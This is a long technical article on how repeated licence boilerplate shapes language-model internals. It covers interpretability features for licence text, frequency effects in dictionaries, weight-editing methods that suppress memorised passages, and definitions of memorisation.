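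The paper gives a simple formula for the effect. Suppose a model sees $n$ documents that express $K$ different meanings, and let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning instead of surface form. The documents are then worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent ones. With 10 million documents and a million meanings, that is 5 million if $\rho$ is 0.1, but only 1.7 million if $\rho$ is 0.5.

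Kazdan and colleagues also trained models with up to 344 million parameters on limited pools of documents. Small models did about as well as expected even with a small pool, while larger ones fell further and further behind models trained on plenty of different text. A developer who tested a corpus only on small models could miss the problem. These runs used exact copies as a stand-in for reworded text, because the models were too small to treat translations as duplicates.

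Templated texts may act as duplicates simply because their wording is so similar. Two Apache headers with different owners share nearly all their tokens, so even a small model probably gets similar gradients from them. If so, the relevant repeat count is closer to the total for all layouts of the header than to the count for one. The MIT and BSD licences grant similar permissions in different words, and a large model might learn from them partly as if they were copies. Kazdan and colleagues did not compare gradients from licences.

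## Licence features found inside trained models

Sparse autoencoders give a more direct view of what a language model stores about licences, which experiments that repeat ordinary documents can't show. Neuronpedia's *Pythia-70M-Deduped* page lists dictionaries from April 2024 for the small EleutherAI model, and at least thirteen of their latents have labels about software licences. Similar latents exist in larger models from other developers.

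### Thirteen latents in Pythia-70M

Each dictionary has 32,768 latents and covers one type of activation in one of the model's six layers. Some cover the residual stream, the list of 512 numbers that passes from layer to layer. Others cover the numbers that a layer's block of neurons, called an MLP, adds to that list.

| Latent | Layer and activations | Label (shortened) | Tokens it promotes | Active on |
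|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 26851 | First, MLP | File licence information | finding, ye, hence, existence | 1.687% of tokens |
| No. 27951 | Second, residual | Software licensing terms | Redistributions, bsd, programs, IMPLIED | 0.633% |
| No. 27939 | Second, residual | GNU General Public License | assed, behalf, bsd, harmless | 0.049% |
| No. 25173 | Third, MLP | Apache License | Character fragments, Materials | 0.050% |
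| No. 26528 | Third, MLP | Warranties and the GPL | Character fragments | 0.232% |
| No. 24016 | Third, MLP | Software licences | Character fragments | 0.022% |
| No. 24083 | Third, MLP | Software licences | Character fragments, mie | 0.072% |
| No. 23564 | Third, MLP | Licensing or permissions | Character fragments | 0.062% |
| No. 11719 | Third, residual | Licence permissions and conditions | hereby, rights, harmless, Permission | 0.138% |
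| No. 12274 | Third, residual | Blocks of licence or copyright information | Character fragments, chitz | 0.076% |
| No. 29029 | Third, residual | Licensing and usage rights | rights, appellant, attorney, hereinafter | 0.135% |
| No. 29073 | Third, residual | Licence-related terms | Appeal, Agreement, arser, dire | 0.060% |
| No. 12350 | Fifth, residual | Software licensing and conditions | disclaimer, WARRANTY, COPYRIGHT, Redistributions | 0.052% |

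The labels and the promoted tokens are separate pieces of evidence. GPT-4o mini wrote each label from tokens paired with the latent's activation on them. The promoted tokens come from the model's weights. If $\mathbf{d}$ is the latent's direction and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then

$$\Delta = W_U\,\mathbf{d}$$

gives the amount by which one unit of the latent directly raises or lowers each score. The calculation ignores everything that later layers do with the latent, so it is more informative near the end of the model than near the start.

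Neuronpedia lists no known activations for any of the thirteen features, so the labels are the only clue to what their strongest examples have in common.

The fifth-layer latent has the most convincing combination of label and tokens. The BSD licence requires "Redistributions" of a program to keep the copyright notice and the "disclaimer" that follows, and it ends with a warranty paragraph in capitals. No. 27951 also promotes words from this licence, including "bsd", but it is active about twelve times as often and promotes "attorney" as well. No. 11719 fits the MIT licence, which begins "Permission is hereby granted" and then lists the "rights" of persons "to whom" the software is supplied.

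Other labels look too narrow. No. 29029 promotes "appellant" and "hereinafter", which suggests legal language in general, including court opinions. No. 29073 affects blank space much more than it affects any legal word, lowering the scores of several long runs of spaces by 4.23 while raising its most promoted token, "Appeal", by only 1.31. The GPL latent in the second layer promotes "bsd", the name of a different licence, along with fragments such as "bage" and "woods".

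All five MLP latents from the third layer mainly promote fragments of unusual characters, which the tokeniser splits into single bytes. One fragment is at the top of the Apache latent's list and also appears in the lists for the GPL and permissions latents, so it probably has little to do with any one licence. The GPL latent suppresses "PLIED", a piece of "IMPLIED", more than any other token, although one might expect a latent for warranty text to promote it. Later layers may change these effects, so the token lists neither confirm nor refute the labels.

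The label for latent No. 26851 is probably wrong or incomplete. The latent is active on one token in 59, far more often than one would expect for licence information, and it promotes words unrelated to licences.

The activation rates come from 32,768 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The Apache latent is active on 0.050% of these, or roughly 2,100 tokens. Those tokens could fill about 16 passages or occur one at a time in 2,100 passages, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the latent stays active throughout a header or responds to a single word.

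### Why document deduplication leaves these latents

Both the Pythia model and its dictionaries were trained on the deduplicated version of The Pile. Licence latents are still easy to find because removing duplicate documents leaves the same licence text in files that are otherwise different.

The latents don't show how much deduplication helped. EleutherAI also released a twin model trained on The Pile without deduplication, so someone could train matching dictionaries on the two models and compare their responses to the same licence headers. If the twin had many more licence latents, document deduplication would have reduced the problem without removing it.

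The thirteen latents are examples rather than a complete list, because a search by label misses licence latents with vague labels and includes unrelated latents wrongly labelled as licence latents. Nine of the thirteen come from the third layer, but that may only reflect where the search found results. If every layer has one dictionary each for attention, MLP and residual activations, the set contains about 590,000 latents. Neuronpedia's overview page doesn't count them by topic.

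### Licence text and the word "license" in other models

A latent in the eighteenth of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers resembles the best Pythia examples. According to Neuronpedia, it promotes "License", "Redistributions", "NONINFRINGEMENT" and "MERCHANTABILITY", and is active on 0.023% of tokens. The last two words are rare outside warranty disclaimers. "Redistributions" comes from the BSD licence and "NONINFRINGEMENT" from the MIT licence, so the latent seems to cover several licences instead of one memorised header. It raises the scores of these words by at most 0.18. This figure can't be compared with the 1.95 for the top token in Pythia's fifth layer, because the two models' scores and activations have different scales.

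GPT-2 has a latent that appears to respond to the word "licence" and is active on 0.010% of tokens. Neuronpedia lists "license", "licenses", "licence", "licences", "licensing" and "licensed" among the tokens it promotes. None of its ten most promoted tokens is a word typical of licence boilerplate, such as "hereby" or "WARRANTY". It could help with text about driving licences or television rights as well as software, so it looks more like a generalising feature than a spurious one.

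The training data may explain the difference. The GPT-2 dictionary was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that are mostly prose, while The Pile contains a large amount of code. A dictionary for Gemma 2B, a Google model, was also trained on OpenWebText, and Neuronpedia shows one of its latents promoting "license" and "Licenses". But the models and layers also differ, and two latents are too few to separate these causes.

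A latent in another Google model, Gemma 2 2B, appears to track the slots in a header. The tokens it promotes most include "Date", "Copyright" and "author", and its Neuronpedia labels mention code file headers and copyright notices. Once a model has memorised the fixed wording, most of the remaining loss is in these slots. The latent could be useful for headers with different wording.

A second latent, from a transcoder on the same model, has a misleading label. The label on Neuronpedia lists "Apache", "Licensed" and "obtain a copy", but the latent is active on 7.485% of tokens, about one in 13, and mostly promotes unrelated foreign words and vocabulary entries that ordinary text never uses. The label may describe a few strong examples and leave out everything else the latent responds to.

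### Frequency and the competition for latents

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and its training loss favours those that save the most error across the whole dataset. Suppose that a licence phrase adds a direction of strength $s$ to the activations and that no other latent points that way. Leaving it out costs a squared error of $s^2$. A latent with activation $a$ lowers the cost to

$$(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

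where $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The best activation is $a = s - \lambda/2$, as long as $s$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Subtracting the remaining cost from $s^2$ gives a saving of $(s-\lambda/2)^2$ each time the phrase occurs. If the phrase occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, the average saving is

$$p\left(s-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

For a direction of given strength, the saving is proportional to frequency. If $\lambda$ is 1 and a licence phrase with strength 2 occurs on one token in 2,000, a topic that occurs on one token in 200,000 would need a strength of 15.5 to give the same saving. If the topic's strength is lower, the latent represents the licence phrase instead, even if a researcher would find the topic more interesting.

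Frequency has this effect in much larger dictionaries too. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked whether each name had its own latent. Common names usually had one, but rare names usually didn't.

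A name had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one occurrence in $m$ tokens, where $m$ is the number of live latents (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was around one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues infer that a dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents to have one for a concept found once in a billion tokens.

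If the same rule held for a Pythia dictionary with all 32,768 latents live, the threshold would be about 0.003% of tokens. Every latent in the table is active more often than that. In a corpus of 200 billion tokens, roughly the size of the deduplicated Pile, 0.003% is about 6 million tokens. A word that occurs once per header would need 6 million headers to reach the threshold, but a 130-token header, counted in full, would need only about 47,000 occurrences. A small dictionary may therefore have room for a latent that covers a whole header but not for one that covers a single unusual word in it. The rule comes from one-word names in a much larger model, so these numbers are only rough.

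A missing latent doesn't mean the model lacks the knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. A model can also represent something through a combination of general features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Similarly, a model could represent a rare licence by combining "software licence" with the name of the university that wrote it.

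It is also unclear whether a licence latent exists because the licence was frequent in the model's training data, in the dictionary's, or in both. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which dataset mattered for names, because they trained their dictionaries on text very similar to the model's own training data. The Pythia dictionaries have the same limitation.

### Dictionaries built around common word sequences

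*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) tested how far a dictionary simply follows the most common text in its training data, using the family of GPT-2 dictionaries that contains the "license" latent above. It compared latents with n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ tokens, and estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

The researchers looked most closely at layer 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers, where single tokens activated 76% of the latents. They predicted which tokens would activate each of these latents. Their prediction matched the strongest token for 39% of them and at least one activating token for 66%. A minority of all the layer's latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and those latents tended to have more interesting meanings. The researchers also read through the first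 21 latents in the dictionary and found that more than half just represented tokens or short sequences, such as "Pier", "recipe" or the "s" in "20s".

They attribute this pattern to two causes. First, some n-grams in OpenWebText are more than a million times as common as a typical one, so the autoencoder is trained on their activations far more often. Second, the last few tokens largely determine an activation vector, even in later layers. In GPT-2, a vector computed from only the last three tokens was generally close to the one computed from the full text. An autoencoder can therefore remove much of its error by memorising common n-grams, and the error was indeed lower for more frequent tokens.

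These experiments didn't involve licences, but the same argument applies to them. A 130-token header contains 125 different six-token sequences if none repeats. If the header occurs 50,000 times, each of those sequences occurs at least that often. One popular licence can therefore add more than a hundred entries to the list of common sequences, and the autoencoder might use several latents for them.

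To free latents for other features, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the autoencoder a lookup table with one learned vector $\mathbf{w}_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d + \mathbf{w}_t$$

The table supplies the part of the activation that depends on the current token alone, so the latents only have to account for the rest. Fewer than 5% of the latents in the new dictionaries responded to any single token. The new dictionaries reconstructed activations equally well with about 25% fewer active latents. Dooms and Wilhelm rated the complexity of a small sample of latents from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), and the average for one autoencoder design rose from 1.7 to 3.0.

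With this method, replacing a model's activations with their reconstructions also harmed its predictions less. At the first of three layers the researchers tested in Pythia-1.4B, the relative increase in loss fell from 7.6% to 4.5%. The comparison is preliminary because they trained these dictionaries on only 70 million tokens.

A table for single tokens could do much of what the GPT-2 "license" latent does. It would do less of what a latent for a whole header does, because most words in a licence also occur elsewhere and it is their familiar sequence that makes the licence recognisable. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences, which might also capture common licence phrases.

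### Feature splitting

As dictionaries grow, several more specific latents can replace a general one. Researchers call this feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one latent for software licences, while a larger one might have separate latents for Apache, BSD and the GPL. A still larger dictionary might have separate latents for the opening of each licence and its warranty disclaimer.

A split can lower the training loss even when the model has a single general feature for licences. Suppose that every licence activates this feature at strength 3, that Apache and BSD each add their own feature at strength 1, and that all three features are at right angles. A single latent in the general direction misses the specific part, which adds an error of 1 on every licence token. Two latents, one for each licence, can point along the combined directions and activate at strength $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}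 = 3.16$. This removes the error and raises the penalty only from $3\lambda$ to $3.16\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the split lowers the loss by 0.84 per licence token.

A third option is to keep the general latent and add a specific one for each licence. This matches how the model works in the example, but two latents are active at once, and the penalty is about $4\lambda$. Training therefore favours separate Apache and BSD latents, and the general licence feature disappears from the dictionary although it is still in the model. The gain from splitting is proportional to how often the licences occur, so common licences should split first.

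Dooms and Wilhelm's comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes fits this account. The smallest dictionary had no room for latents that responded to individual tokens or small groups of them. Medium-sized dictionaries had latents for several tokens, and the largest had many for specific tokens. Common tokens had their own latents, while rarer tokens shared one with others of similar meaning. If licences follow the same pattern, an unusual university licence might still share a latent with BSD in dictionaries much larger than those in which Apache first gets its own.

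Templeton and colleagues found a latent in their dictionary of 1 million latents that responds to famous tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge, and one in their dictionary of 34 million that responds mainly to the bridge itself.

Some of the Pythia licence latents look like parts of a single feature that was split. Latents 24016 and 24083 come from the same dictionary, and GPT-4o mini gave both the label "references to software licenses". Latent 24083 is active about three times as often and suppresses closing brackets and semicolons, which makes sense inside a comment, where code punctuation is unlikely. Latent 24016 has no such pattern, so the two may respond to different licences or to different parts of one.

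The shared label could also be too vague to express a real difference. To show a split, someone would need a smaller dictionary for the same activations, with one latent that is active wherever either of these two is. They would need separate tests to tell whether the model uses the two as different features.

### Single neurons

Researchers have recently returned to studying a model's own neurons directly, without training a dictionary. A neuron that responded only to licences would in one respect be stronger evidence of a licence feature than a dictionary latent, because no sparsity penalty could have created it.

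Single neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata argues that neurons in image models become more specific as models grow, so that several neurons for particular kinds of car replace a single neuron for cars. If the same happens with licences in language models, a small model would have a general licence neuron and a large one might have a neuron for the Apache licence, so the split would be in the model itself rather than in a dictionary.

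In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That would be a fairly easy test for a licence neuron, since random text seldom resembles a licence. Comparing licences with other legal prose would be a harder test.

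Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An automatic description of when the neuron is active omits the name. The labels on Neuronpedia's licence latents also describe only when a latent is active, so they could leave out a shared output too.

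The prominent examples in this work are names, places and concepts such as Trump, the Titanic and Colorado, not licences or page templates. Even if researchers found a licence neuron, other parts of the model might also contribute to recalling a header. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind similarly warns in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it.

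## Where repeated text is stored in the weights

Latents and neurons show what is active inside a model while it reads a licence, but the model can recite the licence only because its weights store the text. If some weights stored only recited passages, deleting them would leave the rest of the model unharmed. Researchers have come fairly close to this. They can suppress most recitation, but doing so also impairs the model's arithmetic and its recall of rarer facts.

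### Curvature of the loss

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted weights by the curvature of the loss. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. Late in training the average gradient is close to zero, so moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about

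$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\epsilon^2$$

A change in a sharply curved direction does a lot of damage, and a change in a flat direction does almost none.

Earlier studies measured curvature for one training example at a time and found it unusually high for memorised examples, since a slight change to the weights can break an exact match. Averaging over many examples reverses the result. Suppose a million passages all rely on a direction for grammar, with a curvature of 1, and one memorised passage also relies on a direction of its own, with a curvature of 100. Averaged over all the passages, the grammar direction has a curvature of 1 and the memorised passage's own direction has a curvature of 0.0001, because it is flat for the other 999,999 passages.

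Nobody can measure all this exactly in a large model. The full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs would need about $2\times10^{15}$ entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which builds the table from two much smaller ones:

$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{\top}]$$

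Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation vector that enters the weight matrix, $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one table by every entry of the other. $A$ records which input directions are often active, and $G$ records which output directions affect the loss. For the matrix above, $A$ and $G$ have 138 million entries in total. The researchers computed both from about 20 million tokens of training text for OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public.

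The eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$ are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that gives its strength. Pairing eigenvector $\mathbf{u}_i$ of $G$ with eigenvector $\mathbf{v}_j$ of $A$ gives a component that reads from $\mathbf{v}_j$ and writes to $\mathbf{u}_i$. Its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The weight matrix $W$ is a sum of such components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \big(\mathbf{u}_i^{\top} W \mathbf{v}_j\big)\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}$$

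To edit the model, the researchers rank the components by curvature, keep the top ones until they reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and delete the rest. If $G$ has eigenvalues of 9 and 1 and $A$ has eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The largest accounts for 72% of the total, so with a 60% threshold the researchers would keep it and delete the other three.

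### Deleting the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues applied a 60% threshold to the matrices that feed the neurons in three of the model's 32 layers. The edited model still completed 3.4% of the training passages that the original model could continue exactly for 48 tokens. Exact recall of historical quotations, which were not used to choose the layers, fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, or about 0.18 nats per token. That is a substantial cost, nearly as large as the gap that Hernandez and colleagues give between models with 800 million and 400 million parameters. Other abilities suffered very unevenly:

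| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The result on quotations suggests that different recited passages have something in common in how the weights store them. Another method, BalancedSubnet, learns from a list of memorised passages which weights to switch off. It left intact 6.0% of passages similar to those on the list, but 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit needed such a list only to choose which layers to edit.

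Curvature may not be essential, though. A simpler edit, which drops the weakest directions of the weight matrices without using any data, left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, at a slightly lower perplexity. The curvature edit did clearly better on quotations only in a smaller model, with one billion parameters, where it left 27.7% and the simpler edit left 39.6%.

Suppressed text can also come back. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the average length of the matching output rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They expect further training could also restore some memories.

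The separation was cleaner in an image classifier that the same researchers trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The edit reduced the share of random labels that the classifier repeated from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share of those images that it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Forgetting the random labels did little harm because they were wrong, whereas the memorised continuation of a licence header is correct.

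### Arithmetic and rare facts

The drop in mathematics came mostly from arithmetic errors. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On a problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, then gave 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

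Arithmetic problems, like memorised passages, activated the flat directions more than ordinary text did. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many sums, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms rarely used for other text. Their measurements are consistent with both explanations, because a low average curvature shows only that few examples depend on a direction. A flat direction may therefore hold a memorised footer or part of the model's ability to add, so flatness alone doesn't show that a direction is spurious.

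The apparent gains in reasoning also call for some caution. Accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but in the paper's printed example, the edited model reaches the right answer through two wrong steps.

The edit seems to reduce recall of less common facts more than common ones. It barely changed the model's accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original. The ranking by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

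### What the curvature edit does to boilerplate

The test passages contained some boilerplate. Merullo and colleagues removed near-identical continuations, such as template code and comments, so that common templates would not dominate the sample, but notices from web pages remained. In the smaller model, a notice about which HTML tags readers could use in comments became a remark about hosting options. A request to upgrade Flash was almost unchanged.

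On a separate set of familiar prompts, the edited 7B model no longer continued "Lorem Ipsum" with the usual description of dummy text, but it still completed the opening of the US Constitution and the sentence about the quick brown fox. Perhaps the most common strings survive the edit for the same reason as the most common facts, but a handful of examples is too few to establish that.

The mathematics doesn't determine what would happen to a licence header either. In the example with a million passages, a memorised passage with 10,000 copies would have an average curvature of 1, the same as grammar, and the edit would keep its direction. But K-FAC draws the "correct" token from the model's own predictions. For a token with probability $p$, the average squared gradient at the output is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Text that the model predicts almost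 perfectly therefore adds little curvature however often it occurs. Repetition raises curvature while certainty lowers it, and the paper does not break its results down by repeat count.

### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took a model's weights apart without first deciding what counts as memorised. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they trained it on part of The Pile. They wrote each of its 24 main weight matrices as a sum of pieces:

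$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{U}_c\mathbf{V}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it reads a single direction, $\mathbf{V}_c$, and writes a single direction, $\mathbf{U}_c$. These directions don't have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces. The finished decomposition used 9,972, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

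A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies every piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with $g_c = 1$ always stays whole. A piece with $g_c = 0$ may be present, absent or partly present, and the model's output should hardly change whichever it is. This must hold for any combination of unneeded pieces. There are far too many combinations to try, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser has chosen to do the most damage.

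The rule prevents a decomposition from being a lookup table. Without it, a decomposition could have one piece for every training example and reproduce the output perfectly by switching on only the piece for the current example, which would not explain how the model works. Under the rule, the pieces for other examples may be switched on at the same time, and they would make the output wrong.

The same reasoning applies to licences. Suppose a model has one general mechanism for licence text, and a decomposition splits it into an Apache piece and a BSD piece, each able to produce the mechanism's full output. The BSD piece counts as unneeded on an Apache header, so the rule allows it to stay on. If it does, both pieces respond, the output is twice as strong as it should be, and the split fails the test. A sparse autoencoder has no such test, and its sparsity penalty can reward the same split.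 A licence piece that passed the test would therefore be better evidence of a separate mechanism than a licence latent from a sparse autoencoder.

The rule seems to work in practice. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost as fast as the dictionary.

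The paper describes no piece for licences or page templates. The closest are one that is active on titles and introductions, especially those of scientific papers, and several that are active in HTML and other markup. Six pieces respond to the first character of an emoticon and to little else. The researchers made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces by changing the output of one of these six. They chose this case because it was unusually clean, but it shows that the method can isolate something as narrow as a stock string.

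Goodfire's *Paper Summary* includes an interactive browser in which anyone can look for a piece of the weights that handles licence text. Rarity alone would not have hidden such a piece, because a piece counts as in use if its average importance is above one in a million, and the Apache latent in Pythia-70M is active on about 500 tokens in a million.

### Small circuits and what they leave out

The decomposition is imperfect. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 nats when the researchers scaled unneeded pieces at random, and a longer search could still find combinations that wrecked the output completely.

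The search for harmful combinations exposed a weakness in a common way of finding circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a particular task. Given "The princess lost", the full model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. With all but six pieces removed, the probability rose to 0.895. But when the optimiser could switch the other pieces back on in the worst combination, it fell below 0.0005. Under the same test, a set of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443. The six pieces can produce the word on their own, but the full model also uses many others to choose it.

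Circuit studies of recited passages may have the same problem. Lasy and colleagues found that the mechanisms for preventing recitation transferred well between kinds of text, while those for starting it depended more on the context. If their circuits are like the six pieces, a model may store much more of a passage than is held in a circuit that can reproduce it.

### Editing one passage at a time

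*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that targets single memorized passages. Each neuron adds its activation $a_i$ times an output vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ to the model's state. The method changes the vector and leaves the activation alone, because setting the activation to zero would remove everything the neuron does, including anything unrelated to the passage.

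For a chosen token in the passage, the method finds the layers that favour that token most and the neurons in them that contribute most. It then computes a change $\mathbf{z}$ to each neuron's vector that lowers the score of that token $t$ and disturbs the other scores as little as possible:

$$\min_{\mathbf{z}} \lVert W_U\,\mathbf{z} - \delta\,\mathbf{e}_t \rVert_2^2$$

$W_U$ turns activations into token scores, $\delta$ is the requested change, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. The solution is only approximate because about 50,000 token scores depend on just 4,096 dimensions. For some tokens, the method achieves less than a twentieth of the requested change, and those edits tend to fail.

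The researchers tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce almost exactly for 20 tokens. After making at most five vector changes per passage, they could still recover 24.5% of the passages using 21 attempts with varied methods of choosing tokens. Zeroing the selected neurons instead left 71.9% recoverable, so most of these neurons were not dedicated to the passage. With 20 vector changes, 2.1% remained recoverable.

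The changes also damage the model's predictions of the same words in other contexts. After five changes, the model got wrong 19.3% of the target tokens it had previously predicted correctly in those contexts, and after 20 changes, 53.3%. For a licence header, the targets would be words such as "software" and "warranty", which also appear in ordinary prose.

Perplexity also rises as edits accumulate. It started at 16.6 and had risen by 1.3 after 50 passages. After 100, it had risen by between 1.5 and 108, depending on the order of the edits. A corpus contains far more than 100 boilerplate passages, so this isn't a practical way to remove them all from a model. The method also transferred poorly to three other models, where an older method that makes hundreds of changes per passage suppressed more text.

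Hakimi and colleagues took their OLMo-7B passages from books and web pages, not code, and did not report boilerplate separately. Eichin and colleagues also excluded code. None of this work reports an edit aimed at a licence header.

### Early layers or late ones

The studies disagree about which layers matter, but two point to the lower ones. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) found that memorised paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers of a small model than other paragraphs did. It also identified a low-layer attention head that attends mainly to rare tokens. Eichin and colleagues found that training overwrites recited passages mostly in the lower layers.

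The edits instead point to late layers. Merullo and colleagues searched for the best layers to edit and chose layers 23 to 25, counting from zero, in a 32-layer model. When Hakimi and colleagues allowed five changes per passage, they made 91% of them in the last eight layers. That figure partly reflects their method, which looks for layers that directly favour the next token, and these tend to be late. The older method spread its changes more widely, with 48% in the last eight layers.

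Both results could be right if early layers detect a passage from a few distinctive tokens and later layers produce its text. Editing the later layers could then stop a model from reproducing a licence, but the early layers would still detect it, and a latent for the licence in those layers would remain.

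## When a feature of repeated text is spurious, and how to test for it

A latent that detects a licence isn't necessarily a fault in the model. Whether to call it spurious depends partly on what a model should learn from text repeated word for word. Researchers disagreed about this in a 2023 online discussion of the toy-model paper by Henighan and colleagues.

### Memorisation or a property of the data

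Olah, one of the paper's authors, argued that language models should know some texts by heart, such as the US Constitution, Shakespeare and the Bible. Another participant doubted that this counts as memorisation, because many documents quote the same Bible verse and a new document might too. On this view, a model that learns the verse has learned a real property of its data, just as when it learns that "York" often follows "New". The participant would reserve the word "memorisation" for a string that occurs in one training example and would almost never appear in another. Another possible sign of memorisation was a much lower loss on the training data than on test data from the same source.

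Olah agreed that the verse is a real property of the data, but used "memorisation" neutrally, to mean a model's ability to produce a long quotation word for word from its opening. The simplest mechanism would be a feature that activates when the last $N$ tokens match an exact pattern and predicts the next token. Such a feature resembles the data-point features of the toy network.

Spam is the hard case. Olah pointed out that models also memorise search-engine spam because it is repeated, and that one might call this overfitting even though the spam is also a property of the training data. For example, the wedding-design passage recurs throughout C4. A test set drawn from C4 contains the passage at the same rate, so a model predicts it equally well in both sets, and comparing the training and test losses doesn't reveal the memorisation. The passage would hardly occur in a corpus of printed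 books. The comparison can show that a feature fits the corpus, but not that the corpus is a good sample of the text people want the model to handle.

Olah made a related point about skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which the first need not be next to the other two. Small models learn some that look sensible and some that look like bugs. The same mechanism produces both, so a researcher can call a skip-trigram a bug only by comparing it with a body of text or a task outside the model.

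### Removing one document from training

A more precise definition compares models that trained on a document with models that didn't. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a document $x$ as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

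Here $S$ is a random subset of the corpus, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ for which the model's top choice is correct. The first average is over subsets that contain $x$, and the second is over subsets that don't. A score of 0.3 means that training on the document raises accuracy on it by 30 percentage points.

Two models are too few to measure the effect of a single document, because random differences between training runs hide it. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three corpora (RealNews, C4 and English Wikipedia), each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. For any given document, about 100 models trained on it and about 300 did not. The models had 112 million parameters and trained for 60 epochs, far more than is usual for large language models.

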